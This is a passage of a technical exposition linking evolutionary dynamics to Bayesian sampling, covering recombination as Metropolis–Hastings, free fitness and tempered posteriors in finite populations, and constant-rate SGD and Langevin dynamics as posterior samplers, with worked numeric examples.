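In the particle filter, every individual is one sample, whereas models of recombination by Chris Watkins and others treat the whole population as one sample. As in the example of the marker that moved between the detective's two hypotheses, the claim is about the long run, in this case how often each possible population occurs over a very long time.

Watkins and Buttkewitz (2014), in *Sex as Gibbs Sampling*, give a version that follows the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm step by step:

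1. Pick one individual, with genome g, at random.
2. Breed a candidate g′ from all the other individuals. For each position in the genome, the candidate copies a randomly chosen member of the population or, with a small probability, mutates.
3. Replace g by g′ with probability f(g′)/f(g), or with certainty if g′ is at least as fit.

They admit that this is not a reasonable biological story, since the newborn has to compete with the only individual that is not its parent. In a more plausible version, everyone breeds equally while alive and fitness is an individual's expected lifespan. Poulton, Altenberg and Watkins (2023), in *Evolution with recombination as a Metropolis-Hastings sampling procedure*, work with this version. Both have the same stationary distribution over populations:

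P(population) is proportional to P_b(population) × f(g₁) × f(g₂) × … × f(g_Np)

P_b, the probability of the population under breeding and mutation without selection, serves as the prior. The product of the individual fitnesses is the likelihood.

Two individuals with one gene are enough to check the formula. Each individual carries allele 1 or allele 0. When one dies, its replacement copies the survivor with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes allele 0 or 1 with equal probability. Without selection, the pair spends 45% of the time as two 1s, 45% as two 0s and 10% as one of each. With selection, carriers of allele 1 live for 2 units of time on average and carriers of allele 0 for 1 unit. The likelihoods of the three states, in the same order, are then 4, 1 and 2, so the stationary probabilities should be 73%, 18% and 8%.

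These probabilities are the shares of time the population spends in each state in the long run, because moves between any two states balance. The population has two 1s with probability 0.735. They die at a combined rate of 1 per unit of time, and a tenth of the replacements are 0s, so moves from "two 1s" to "one of each" happen at a rate of 0.735 × 0.1, or about 0.073. The mixed state has probability 0.082. There the 0 dies at a rate of 1 and nine-tenths of its replacements are 1s, so the reverse move happens at a rate of 0.082 × 0.9, also about 0.073. This property, that every move is as frequent as its reverse in the long run, is called detailed balance.

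Recombination needs at least two genes. A newborn then takes its allele at each position from a separately chosen member of the population, so breeding alone creates no associations between positions, but selection creates them by removing bad combinations. Poulton and colleagues found to their surprise that the resulting distribution is exactly the posterior of a known statistical model, a product of Dirichlet processes (distributions that statisticians use for grouping data). Oddly, every data point in the statistical model has the same value, because all genomes face the same fitness function.

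The exact match depends on conditions that real organisms mostly don't meet.

- **Many parents.** Each newborn draws on the whole population. With two parents, a child resembles each parent more than they usually resemble each other, so an observer with long enough genomes can tell which individuals have both parents still alive. That reveals the direction of time and breaks detailed balance. Watkins and Buttkewitz sketch a proof and doubt that any plausible two-parent model avoids the problem.
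- **Selection through survival.** If fitter individuals instead have more offspring per unit of time, detailed balance fails again. They show this with two individuals and two genes. If one of the four genotypes is twice as fecund as the others and mutation is rare, the population is about twice as likely to go round a certain loop of four states in one direction as in the other.
- **Fixed fitness.** A genome's fitness cannot depend on who else is in the population or change over time.
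- **Simple mutation.** A mutant allele comes from a fixed distribution, whatever the old allele was. With two alleles per position this is no restriction, but with more than two it is.

When these conditions fail, the population may still have a stationary distribution, but the formula no longer gives it.

The strength of the prior is roughly the population size times the mutation rate. The mutation rate per birth stays about the same as a population grows, so a larger population has a stronger prior, whereas a statistician's prior stays fixed as the sample grows.

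Even when the formula is exact, a population may take too long to reach the distribution it gives. Poulton and colleagues consider 100 individuals with 26 genes each, where only one genotype has high fitness. At the strength of selection where the population is equally likely to consist mostly of that genotype or not, they calculate that moving between the two states takes more than 1.6 billion births and deaths. The posterior is then a poor guide to the state of such a population on any realistic timescale. Watkins and Buttkewitz note that statisticians regard this kind of sampler as naive and inefficient, and ask how it could explain the evolution of complex organisms. They leave open whether two-parent reproduction adds something essential or is a worse version of the same method.

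### The objection from causal inference

Iacovacci instead concludes from the failure of Bayes's rule under mutation that evolution is best understood as causal inference, at least in asexual organisms with one copy of each gene in a static environment. Each mutation is a natural experiment in which the mutant offspring is the treated unit and the parent, which has the same genes apart from the mutation, is the control. The difference in their fitness is the causal effect of the mutation.

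From this he derives a formula for the change in mean fitness over one generation. For each parent type j, let τⱼ be the average change in fitness that mutation causes in its offspring, counting unmutated offspring as zero. Then

change in f̄ = Var(f) / f̄ + (average of f × τ) / f̄

where both Var(f), the variance of fitness, and the average are over the parents. The first term is the effect of selection and is never negative. The second is the effect of mutation.

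In the coin population, mean fitness starts at 1.667 with a variance of 0.222, so selection adds 0.222/1.667 = 0.133. A tenth of A's offspring become B and lose one unit of fitness, so τ is −0.1 for A. A fifth of B's offspring gain one unit, so τ is +0.2 for B. Weighting these by fitness and frequency gives −0.067, and dividing by the mean gives mutation's contribution, −0.04. The two contributions sum to 0.093, which matches the rise in mean fitness from 1.667 to 1.76.

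Iacovacci acknowledges that this is a case of the Price equation, an identity that holds without any causal assumptions. To interpret τ as the causal effect of mutation, he adds assumptions, mainly that mutations occur independently of their effects on fitness and that one individual's mutation does not change another's fitness.

The claim that this makes selection a form of causal inference is harder to defend. Iacovacci describes selection as retaining mutations whose effect is not negative. That works when nearly everyone has the parent's type, because the mutant then competes mostly with copies of its parent. If one offspring in 1,000 carries a mutation that makes it 10% fitter, mutants make up about 0.0011 of the next generation instead of 0.001. In a mixed population, a type has to be fitter than average to increase its share. If types A, B and C have fitnesses 1, 2 and 4, a mutation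 from A to B doubles its carrier's fitness, but B's share falls once C is common enough to push the average above 2. In a finite population, which the formula does not cover, drift can also remove a mutation that is fitter than both its parent and the average.

He also argues that the error threshold, the mutation rate above which selection can no longer maintain the fittest type, has no parallel in the Bayesian framework. He places it where the two terms of the formula cancel, but they cancel at any balance between mutation and selection. In the coin population they settle at +0.074 and −0.074 while the fitter type still makes up 84%, so cancellation does not identify the threshold. The hidden Markov model does offer at least a rough parallel. If someone replaces the coin at random after every flip, the detective cannot use earlier flips to predict the next one.

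The filtering view treats mutation as the Bayesian prediction that the hidden state may have changed. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2025) also matches mutation with prediction, for populations with continuous traits. Iacovacci knows this reading and writes out the same two half-steps, but he treats the mutation step as the point where the analogy with learning ends, rather than as an ordinary part of inference about a changing world.

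This reply works best for changing environments, but Iacovacci's case is static. An optimal Bayesian in a static environment would not expect the state to change, so a population with mutation behaves like a Bayesian who wrongly expects it to. The mutation matrix describes copying errors, and nothing in the equation makes those errors match changes in the environment. Selection on the mutation rate might bring them closer, but that would need a separate argument.

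The causal account measures a mutation's effect on its carrier, which the filtering view leaves out, but it doesn't cover what a population's frequencies predict about future environments. Both accounts also start from a complete list of types and the probabilities of mutating between them. For real genomes, that list is far too long to write down, and most of the types on it have never existed.

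## Free fitness and where a finite population is found in the long run

When mutation is rare, a small population holds only one type at a time, and evolution becomes a random walk from one type to another. In the long run, the share of time the population spends at each type follows a tempered posterior, in which the exponent on the likelihood is roughly the population size.

### The chance that a mutant takes over

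Selection enters the Moran model, described earlier for drift alone, if individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness. Suppose that a single mutant appears whose fitness is r times that of the residents. The number of mutants rises when a mutant's copy replaces a resident and falls when a resident's copy replaces a mutant. Both events need one individual of each kind. They differ only in which of the two reproduces, so a rise is always r times as likely as a fall. The mutant's fixation probability, the chance that its descendants take over, works out as

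fixation probability = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^Np)

or simply 1/Np if r = 1. In a population of 101, a mutant that is 1% fitter than the residents takes over with a probability of 1.56%, and a neutral one with a probability of 0.99%. If instead the residents are 1% fitter than the mutant, it still takes over with a probability of 0.58%.

The long-run formula needs only the ratio of the first and last of these numbers, and there is a way to get it without the formula above. Take any sequence of rises and falls by which a single fitter mutant takes over, and swap every rise for a fall and every fall for a rise. The swapped sequence is one by which a single less fit mutant takes over from the fitter type. The original starts at 1 mutant and ends at Np, so it has Np − 1 more steps in the fitter type's favour than against it. The swapped sequence has Np − 1 more steps against it. The original is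 therefore r^(Np − 1) times as probable, and since this is true of every such sequence, it is true of the totals:

(chance that the fitter type replaces the less fit) / (chance of the reverse) = r^(Np − 1)

For r = 1.01 and Np = 101, that is 1.01^100, or about 2.7, which matches 1.56/0.58.

A larger population makes harmful mutations much less likely to fix, but beneficial ones only somewhat less likely. *Formal properties of the probability of fixation* (2013) splits the fixation probability into a part that remains in an infinite population, which is zero for harmful mutations, and a part due to finite size, which is the same for a beneficial mutation and its harmful reverse. In a population of 101, the fitter mutant's 1.56% chance of taking over consists of about 0.99 percentage points from the first part and 0.57 from the second. In a population of 1,001, the second part is almost zero.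 The fitter mutant still takes over about 1% of the time, but the less fit one does so only about once in 2.1 million attempts.

### Balancing the two flows

Let type A have a fitness of 1 and type B a fitness of 1.01, and write u(A→B) for the probability that an offspring of A is a B. While the population consists of A, about Np × u(A→B) mutants of type B appear per generation, and each has the same small chance of taking over. In the long run, the population moves from A to B as often as from B to A:

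p(A) × Np × u(A→B) × fix(B replaces A) = p(B) × Np × u(B→A) × fix(A replaces B)

The population size in front cancels, and the ratio of the fixation probabilities is the power of r just derived. What remains is

p(B)/p(A) = [u(A→B) / u(B→A)] × [f(B)/f(A)]^(Np − 1)

If the two types were equally fit, the second bracket would be 1. The first bracket is therefore the odds that mutation alone would produce. The long-run distribution under mutation alone is the neutral distribution, p0. With any number of types, the same balance between each pair gives

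p(type) is proportional to p0(type) × f(type)^ν

where ν = Np − 1.

| Population size | Odds of B to A from mutation alone | Long-run odds of B to A | Share of time on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 : 1 | 2.7 : 1 | 73% |
| 1,001 | 1 : 1 | 21,000 : 1 | 99.995% |
| 101 | 1 : 10 | 0.27 : 1 | 21% |
| 1,001 | 1 : 10 | 2,100 : 1 | 99.95% |

In the last two rows, mutation favours the less fit type by 10 to 1. A population of 101 then spends most of its time on that type, although selection favours B in every generation. Mutation and selection balance at a population size of about 232. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* uses the same distribution for proteins and calls the mutation term a mutational entropy. If the types are phenotypes instead of genotypes, p0 also favours phenotypes that more genotypes produce. *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia,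 Cuesta and colleagues, 2020) reports that the number of genotypes per phenotype often differs by many orders of magnitude.

The exponent depends on the details of reproduction. Haldane, Manhart and Morozov (2013), in *Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites*, give the formula for a wide class of population models. In it, ν is Np − 1 for the Moran model and 2(Np − 1) for the Wright–Fisher model, where drift is half as strong per generation. At a population size of 101, a 1% advantage therefore gives odds of 7.3 to 1 in the Wright–Fisher model, compared with 2.7 to 1 in the Moran model. According to *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution*, the exponent is Np − 2 in a Moran model where one individual dies first and the others then compete to fill its place. In the recombination sampler of the previous section,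 it was Np because the fitter type lives longer and so has fewer births at which to mutate. For real populations, biologists replace Np by the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift.

Because the flows balance, harmful replacements are exactly as common as beneficial ones once the population has reached its long-run distribution, for any fitness differences and any population size. At Np = 101 with unbiased mutation, for example, the population spends 73% of its time on B, where 0.58% of mutants take over, and 27% on A, where 1.56% do. Multiplying the share of time by the share of mutants that take over gives 0.42% in both cases. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, point out that this equality contradicts a basic tenet of the nearly neutral theory, which emphasises the fixation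 of slightly harmful mutations by drift.

de Vladar and Barton (2011), in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, note the resemblance to the Metropolis algorithm, the forerunner of the Metropolis–Hastings method that moved a marker between the detective's hypotheses. Mutation proposes a new type, and fixation accepts or rejects it. An algorithm aimed at the same distribution for A and B would always accept a move to B and accept a move to A 37% of the time. The population accepts 1.56% and 0.58% of these moves. The ratio is the same, so the long-run distribution is too, but the population takes about 64 times as many proposals to get there.

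### Free fitness

The long-run distribution does not maximise mean fitness, or a population of 101 would never leave B. It maximises free fitness, which for any distribution q over types is

free fitness of q = (mean of ln f under q) − (1/ν) × KL(q, p0)

The first term rewards fit types, and the second penalises distance from what mutation alone would produce. The penalty is smaller in a larger population.

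The proof takes two lines. Write Z for the sum of p0 × f^ν over all types, the number that makes the long-run probabilities add up to 1, so that ln p = ln p0 + ν ln f − ln Z. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(q, p) = KL(q, p0) − ν × (mean of ln f under q) + ln Z

and rearranging gives

free fitness of q = (ln Z)/ν − (1/ν) × KL(q, p)

The last term is zero only when q = p, so free fitness is highest there, at (ln Z)/ν. For any other distribution q, it is lower by (1/ν) × KL(q, p).

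The case where mutation favours A by 10 to 1 at Np = 101 shows the trade-off. The last three columns are multiplied by ν = 100 to make them readable.

| Distribution | Share on B | Mean log fitness | Penalty, KL(q, p0) | Free fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 0% | 0 | 0.095 | −0.095 |
| Neutral distribution | 9% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Long-run distribution | 21% | 0.212 | 0.068 | 0.144 |
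| Even split | 50% | 0.498 | 0.553 | −0.056 |
| All on B | 100% | 0.995 | 2.398 | −1.403 |

The neutral distribution falls short by 0.144 − 0.090 = 0.054, which is also its KL divergence from the long-run distribution.

Suppose that many separate populations of 101 all start on B. Mutation and drift carry most of them to A, so their mean log fitness falls to about a fifth of its starting value, but their free fitness rises throughout. This happens because each step of a Markov chain brings any distribution closer to the stationary one in KL divergence, or at least no further away, so the shortfall in free fitness cannot grow. The rise applies to the distribution over many populations, or to the probabilities for one. A single population still jumps between A and B, and none of its own properties rises steadily.

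Yoh Iwasa introduced free fitness in *Free fitness that always increases in evolution* (1988) and proved that it always increases in any Markov model with a positive steady state. The result is this general because he defines an "index" for each state that makes it hold, and this index can always be calculated backwards from the steady state. The result is biologically informative only when the index is also something biologists can measure separately, such as the logarithm of mean fitness.

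### Population size as inverse temperature

The formula p0 × f^ν is a tempered posterior with p0 as the prior, fitness as the likelihood and ν as 1/T. Since ν increases with population size, larger populations correspond to lower temperatures. Free fitness is the quantity that every tempered posterior maximises.

In the long run, a finite population visits types in the proportions that an infinite population would reach after ν generations of selection, if it started from the neutral distribution. For example, ν is 2 for a Moran population of three individuals. Suppose its types are the three from the section on selection, with fitnesses of 1, 2 and 4, and its neutral distribution is their starting frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the long run, the population spends 10.2%, 24.5% and 65.3% of its time on the three types, which are also their shares after two generations of selection in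 a very large population.

After that, evidence keeps accumulating without limit in the infinite population, and the fittest type eventually takes over. In the finite population, the exponent stays at ν however many generations pass, because drift and mutation erase old gains as fast as selection adds new ones. Even after a million generations in a constant environment, a population of 101 reflects only as much evidence as a Bayesian would have after 100 observations.

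Calling ν an inverse temperature also involves a choice of units. The long-run odds depend on ν × ln f, so a 1% advantage at ν = 100 has nearly the same effect as a 0.1% advantage at ν = 1,000. Haldane and colleagues met this problem when they estimated population size and selective advantage from genome data, because with weak selection only the product of the two affects the distribution. One could equally call f^ν the likelihood and set T to 1. The temperature is meaningful only if one can measure fitness separately or compare populations of different sizes. The same care applies to SGD, whose effective temperature depends on the learning rate and the batch size.

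### From Wright to the present

The exponent is much older than the name. In 1931 Sewall Wright, one of the founders of population genetics, worked out the long-run distribution of an allele's frequency x. In a population of N individuals with two copies of each gene, and with equal mutation rates u in both directions, it is proportional to

(mean fitness)^(2N) × [x(1 − x)]^(4Nu − 1)

de Vladar and Barton set this beside the Boltzmann distribution, with log mean fitness in place of negative energy and 1/(2N) in place of temperature. Wright's formula does not require one type at a time. If 4Nu is above 1, the distribution falls to zero at both ends, and populations usually hold both alleles. If 4Nu is far below 1, it piles up near x = 0 and x = 1, where nearly everyone has the same allele. The odds between the two piles are then the ratio of mean fitnesses raised to the power 2N, which is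 the fixed-type formula again.

Boďová, Tkačik and Barton (2016), in *A general approximation for the dynamics of quantitative traits*, describe what earlier work contributed. Iwasa showed that free fitness increases, using the same measure of entropy as they do, relative to a neutral reference. Sella and Hirsh studied the special case of very rare mutation, and Barton and Coe (2009), in *On the application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, added a term for mutation. The later work uses the equilibrium distribution to approximate populations that are still changing. Boďová and colleagues find this approximation remarkably accurate even when selection and mutation change rapidly.

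de Vladar and Barton complain that physicists rediscovered the free fitness result twice, decades later and with a narrower scope, and they blame the lack of a common language. The language is still loose. *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* uses "free fitness" for the normalising term, which up to a constant is ν times the maximum of the quantity defined here.

### Conditions for the formula

The formula requires mutation to be reversible, meaning that mutation without selection satisfies detailed balance. *From biophysics to evolutionary genetics* shows that if neutral mutation has this property, so does evolution under any fixed fitness function. The condition always holds with two types but can fail with three. Suppose that A mutates only to B, B only to C and C only to A, all at the same rate, in a population of 101. Without selection, the population spends a third of its time at each type. If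 A has a 1% fitness advantage over the other two, the formula predicts shares of 57% for A and 21% each for B and C. The true shares are 51%, 30% and 19%. B and C have the same fitness and the same neutral share, but the population leaves C quickly because the only mutants that arise there are the fitter A.

de Vladar and Barton list other ways in which the balance fails. Recombination or migration can be about as strong as selection, or fitness can depend on the types' frequencies. They also point to signs of imbalance in real genomes, such as changes over time in the share of the DNA letters G and C.

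Mutation also has to be rare, and Haldane and colleagues put a number on it. A mutant that takes over needs about as many generations as there are individuals, but only about one neutral mutant in Np succeeds. The rest disappear quickly, so the average time until a mutant's fate is settled is only about ln Np generations. The gap between mutations must be much longer. For a stretch of DNA with L letters and a mutation rate of u per letter, this means

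u much smaller than 1 / (L × Np × ln Np)

For L = 10 and Np = 1,000, the limit is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. In the simulations, the formula worked well for mutation rates far below the limit. Above it, the formula overestimated the fitness of poor types. At very high rates, the population was close to the neutral distribution because it consisted mostly of new mutants that selection had not yet acted on.

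Baker's yeast is a marginal case. For a stretch of ten letters, the limit is about 27 million individuals given its mutation rate, and its estimated effective population size is about 10 million. More reassuringly, Haldane and colleagues also cite a figure that only about 0.1% of positions vary within a population, so about 99% of ten-letter stretches should have a single version.

The formula can be used in reverse to infer fitness from genomes. Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on or off by binding to short stretches of DNA. Dividing the observed frequency of each binding strength by its frequency under the neutral distribution gives f^ν up to a constant factor. For 12 yeast transcription factors, the resulting fitness curves broadly agree with a simple physical model in which the protein is either bound or not. This agreement supports the formula only indirectly, since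 the method assumes it.

Finally, the population needs time to reach the long-run distribution. With a mutation rate of 10⁻⁶, the simulated populations took about 4 million generations. For yeast, Haldane and colleagues estimate about 5 billion generations, or 2 million years, several times shorter than the time since its last split from another species.

Valleys between fit types can make the wait much longer. The formula's odds for two types do not depend on what lies between them, but the waiting time does. Suppose that the only way from A to a better type passes through one that is 5% less fit than A. In a population of 101, about one in 3,400 mutants of the intermediate type takes over. In a population of 1,001, the chance is below one in 10²³. The larger population would favour the better type far more strongly in the long run, but by this route it would never arrive. (In reality, a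 second mutation can arise among carriers of the first before they die out, which the one-type-at-a-time model leaves out.)

### Noise that does not come from population size

Katsnelson, Wolf and Koonin (2017), in *Towards physical principles of biological evolution*, call the match between effective population size and inverse temperature perhaps the most notable equivalence between physics and evolutionary biology. An infinite population corresponds to absolute zero. In *Thermodynamics of Evolution and the Origin of Life* (2021), the same three and Vitaly Vanchurin are more cautious, arguing that the match is justified only if one ignores other sources of randomness, such as changes in the environment and the extra mutations many organisms undergo under stress. They therefore keep population size and "biological temperature" as separate quantities. The long-run distribution depends on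 the product of population size and inverse temperature, so one can set the inverse temperature to 1 only while the environment stays the same.

Random changes in frequency due to sampling shrink as a population grows, but those due to a fluctuating climate do not. So a population of a billion in an erratic environment may be much less predictable than its size suggests.

Stress-induced mutation fits the objection less well. In the rare-mutation formula, mutation acts through the prior and only the ratios of mutation rates matter, so doubling all the rates leaves the odds of B to A unchanged. If stress doubled the mutation rate only while the population consisted of A, the less fit type, those odds would double from 2.7 to 5.4, whereas a higher temperature would move them towards an even split. The formula fails if mutation becomes too frequent.

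For a change in noise to count as a change in temperature, it must also multiply the log odds between every pair of types, measured relative to p0, by the same factor. Raising ν from 100 to 1,000, for example, multiplies them all by ten. Vanchurin and colleagues derive a similar prediction for their own temperature, that the ratio of log fitnesses between two equilibria should be the same for all organisms. If environmental noise changed some of these log odds by a larger factor than others, no single temperature would describe it.

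They also compare the model of Sella and Hirsh to an ideal gas because, they say, it ignores epistasis, the dependence of one mutation's effect on others. That seems too strict, because the derivation allows each complete genotype to have any fitness, although it does require that mutations not compete with one another at the same time. Haldane and colleagues even use the formula to argue that epistasis is common in yeast binding sites.

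### Fitness flux

If the environment keeps changing, a population may never reach the long-run distribution. Mean fitness also becomes a poor measure of adaptation, because a type can lose fitness when conditions change even if the population stays the same. Mustonen and Lässig (2010), in *Fitness flux and ubiquity of adaptive evolution*, therefore count only the fitness changes caused by changes in the frequencies of types. Fitness flux is a type's current selective advantage multiplied by the rate at which its frequency changes. When one type replaces another under constant selection, the total flux equals the new type's advantage over the old, which is negative if the new type is worse.

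Suppose the environment alternates between a state in which A is 1% fitter than B and one in which B is 1% fitter than A, with periods long enough for populations of 101 to settle. Just after each switch, 73% of populations are on the type that has become worse. By the end of the period, only 27% are. A net 46% have therefore gained about 0.01 in log fitness, so the average flux is about 0.0046 per period. This flux keeps accumulating because the populations adapt after every switch, but mean fitness at the end of each period stays the same.

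Mustonen and Lässig prove an exact identity for such histories, which holds whatever the starting distribution and however selection changes over time, provided that neutral mutation is reversible. One consequence, in the notation used here, is

ν × (average accumulated flux) ≥ change in KL(q, p0)

where q is the distribution over types, now at any moment. In a constant environment, the accumulated flux is just the change in mean log fitness, and the inequality becomes the rule that free fitness cannot fall. In the alternating environment, the KL divergence is the same at the end of every period, so the average flux cannot be negative. Individual populations can still go backwards through drift, but histories with a large loss are exponentially rare.

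The flux can be negative on average while a population shrinks. If B is 1% fitter throughout and mutation is unbiased, reducing the population from 1,001 to 101 lowers the share of time it spends on B from nearly 100% to 73%, which lowers average log fitness by about 0.0027. Growth back to 1,001 reverses the loss. Mustonen and Lässig weight the flux by population size at the time, which makes the loss about 0.27 and the recovery about 2.7, so the total over the cycle is positive.

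Mustonen and Lässig cite an experiment by Burch and Chao that roughly tests the equilibrium side of the theory. Populations of a virus that infects bacteria, kept under constant conditions, settled at fitness levels that did not depend on their history and were higher in larger populations, as the formula predicts. In a long-running experiment with bacteria, also under constant conditions, fitness rose while the flux declined, as expected when a population approaches equilibrium.

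The fitness flux estimated from the genomes of wild fruit flies is positive, at about 10 per replacement when multiplied by population size. At equilibrium, gains and losses would cancel and the average flux would be zero. Mustonen and Lässig suspect that natural populations are rarely at equilibrium. If so, a fruit-fly population is more like a sampler whose target keeps changing before it can converge than like a sample from a tempered posterior.

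## How constant-rate SGD can be tuned to match a posterior

Mandt and colleagues calculate the stationary distribution of SGD with a fixed learning rate and then choose the settings that bring it as close as possible to the posterior. *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2016) gives an earlier version of the argument. With the loss defined earlier, which includes the prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−n × L(θ)). If SGD could match it, drawing posterior samples would take no more computation than ordinary training.

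### Four assumptions and one equation

The calculation needs four assumptions about SGD near a minimum, which we can place at θ = 0.

1. The error in the batch gradient is Gaussian with covariance C/B, where C describes how the gradient varies from one training example to another.
2. C is the same everywhere the weights go.
3. The steps are small enough to treat the path as continuous.
4. The loss is quadratic, L = ½ θᵀAθ. The matrix A, called the Hessian, contains the curvatures of the loss, and the loss curves upwards in every direction.

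A batch gradient is an average over B examples, so the central limit theorem makes its error roughly Gaussian if B is large. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, checked this for one weight of a small, untrained network. The weight's gradients on single images had a distribution with two peaks, but averages over 30 images had one peak and only a slight skew. The second and fourth assumptions are plausible if the weights stay close to a deep minimum, though deep networks often violate them.

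Under these assumptions, SGD follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull towards the centre:

dθ = −ηAθ dt + η √(C/B) dW

Time t counts steps, and dW stands for small independent Gaussian kicks. The stationary distribution is a Gaussian centred on the minimum. A step multiplies θ by (I − ηA), where I is the identity matrix, and adds noise with covariance η²C/B, so the stationary covariance Σ satisfies

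Σ = (I − ηA) Σ (I − ηA) + η²C/B

Multiplying out, cancelling Σ and dividing by η leaves one term, ηAΣA, that is negligible for small steps. Dropping it gives

ΣA + AΣ = (η/B) C

The posterior under the same assumptions is also Gaussian, with covariance A⁻¹/n. This covariance depends on the curvature A and the amount of data n, while SGD's covariance also depends on the gradient noise C, so how well the two can match depends on how C relates to A.

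The assumption of Gaussian gradient noise matters less when the learning rate is very small. Keslin and Wu (2026) prove in *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD* that the suitably rescaled path of SGD approaches a stationary Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process as the learning rate shrinks, even if the gradient noise has heavy tails.

### One weight

With a single weight, A is a number a and C is a number c. The equation becomes 2a × variance = ηc/B, so

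SGD variance = ηc / (2Ba)

posterior variance = 1 / (na)

The two variances are equal when η = 2B/(nc). The curvature cancels, so you only need to estimate the gradient noise to set the learning rate. With n = 10,000, B = 100 and a = c = 1, the learning rate is 0.02 and both variances are 0.0001.

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) gives the variance without assuming small steps. In the notation used here, it is ηc / (Ba(2 − ηa)) when ηa is below 2. At η = 0.02, this is 1% higher than the approximate formula's value. The gap is larger in the earlier example with target values 1, 2 and 6, where n = 3, B = 1, a = 1 and c = 14/3. There, the learning rate that matches the posterior variance is 0.143 under the approximate formula and 0.133 under the exact one. At the example's learning rate of 0.1, the SGD variance is 0.25, compared with 0.33 for the posterior.

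The ratio of the two variances is the temperature at which SGD samples:

T = ηnc / (2B)

With a learning rate ten times larger, 0.2, SGD therefore samples at temperature 10 (or 11 by the exact formula). Because the loss includes the prior, this weakens both the prior and the likelihood, as in the Boltzmann distribution for the detective's coin. A batch ten times smaller has the same effect. So does a training set ten times larger, because the posterior narrows with more data while the spread of SGD stays the same.

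Momentum, a common addition to SGD that carries part of each step into the next, also raises the temperature. Mandt and colleagues show that it scales the covariance by 1/(1 − m), where m is the share carried over, without changing its shape. With the usual m = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.02 gives a temperature of 10, and the rate that matches the posterior drops to 0.002.

### Two weights

Now take a loss with curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and suppose that the model is well specified, meaning that the data really come from it. In that case C equals A, so the gradient noise is also 100 times weaker in the flat direction. The equation then has a simple solution for any A:

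Σ = (η/2B) × I

With n = 10,000, B = 100 and η = 0.02, the variance of SGD's positions is 0.0001 in both the steep and flat directions. The pull towards the minimum is 100 times weaker in the flat direction, but the variance of the gradient noise is also 100 times smaller, so the two effects cancel. The posterior variance is 0.0001 in the steep direction and 0.01 in the flat one. SGD therefore samples at temperature 1 in the steep direction and 0.01 in the flat one, and no single temperature describes it.

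Changing the learning rate doesn't help much. Matching the flat direction would take η = 2, which is exactly where SGD becomes unstable in the steep direction. Mandt and colleagues derive the single rate that minimises the KL divergence from SGD's distribution to the posterior:

η = 2BD / (n × sum of the diagonal entries of C)

where D is the number of weights. In this example it is about 0.04. The divergence falls only from 1.81 to 1.62 (in natural-log units), because the cloud is now nearly twice too wide in the steep direction and still about 50 times too narrow in the flat one, measured by variance.

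A preconditioner repairs the mismatch. It is a matrix H that replaces η in the update and so allows different step sizes in different directions. The best choice is

H = (2B/n) × C⁻¹

In the example, H sets the step size to 0.02 in the steep direction and 2 in the flat one, where the curvature of 0.01 is small enough for the larger step to be stable. The variance in the flat direction becomes 2 × 0.01 / (2 × 100 × 0.01) = 0.01, which matches the posterior. Substituting H into the covariance equation gives Σ = A⁻¹/n for any A and any invertible C, so under the four assumptions preconditioned SGD samples from the exact posterior, whether or not the model is well specified. Preconditioned SGD also needs only about 50 steps for the effect of the starting point to fade in the flat direction, compared with about 5,000 for plain SGD at a rate of 0.02.

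C is difficult to use because it has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Mandt and colleagues also derive the best diagonal preconditioner, which uses only the noise variance of each weight. This is enough in the example, where the noise in the two directions is independent, but not in general. They note that AdaGrad, a popular training method, rescales steps similarly, but uses the square root of these variances. In the example, square-root scaling makes the cloud's variance 10 times larger in the flat direction than in the steep one, when it should be 100 times larger.

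*Stochastic gradient descent based variational inference for infinite-dimensional inverse problems* (2025) handles the flattest directions differently when inferring unknown causes from measured effects. It samples directly from the prior in the directions that the data do not inform, and uses SGD with a tuned learning rate only in the others.

Mandt and colleagues also avoid a preconditioner by averaging the weights over one pass through the data. If the model is well specified and the learning rate is large enough, the averages have nearly the posterior's covariance. But a learning rate that large can make SGD unstable. In the two-weight example, where a pass is 100 steps, their formula gives the averages 57% of the posterior variance in the steep direction and 1% in the flat one. The weights move too slowly in the flat direction to get far in 100 steps. The method needs the number of batches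 per pass to be much larger than the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, and here both are 100.

### Langevin dynamics

The approach so far takes the noise that SGD happens to have and adjusts the step size to suit it. Langevin dynamics adds noise of the right size instead. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, combined it with random batches. In the notation used here, their update is

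θ(new) = θ(old) − η × [batch gradient] + Gaussian noise with variance 2η/n in every direction

For one weight, the added noise alone would give a variance of (2η/n) / (2ηa) = 1/(na), which is the posterior variance whatever the values of η and c. The batch noise is still there, however, and it raises the temperature from 1 to

T = 1 + ηnc / (2B)

The extra term is the temperature of plain SGD. As η shrinks it vanishes, and Langevin dynamics approaches the posterior. Plain SGD approaches temperature 0, at which the weights sit at the minimum. In the two-weight example, the small-step formulas give these temperatures:

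| Learning rate | SGD, steep direction | SGD, flat direction | Langevin, steep direction | Langevin, flat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.01 | 2 | 1.01 |
| 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.1 | 1.001 |

At the learning rate where plain SGD has exactly the correct variance in the steep direction, Langevin dynamics has twice the correct variance there, because it adds as much noise as the gradients already supply. At a tenth of that rate, Langevin dynamics has nearly the correct variance in both directions.

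Welling and Teh let the step size fall towards zero during the run. Early on, the batch noise dominates and the algorithm behaves like ordinary SGD. Later, the added noise dominates and the same update rule acts as a sampler. They suggest collecting samples only once the ratio of batch noise to added noise is far below 1 in every direction. For one weight, this ratio is again ηnc/(2B).

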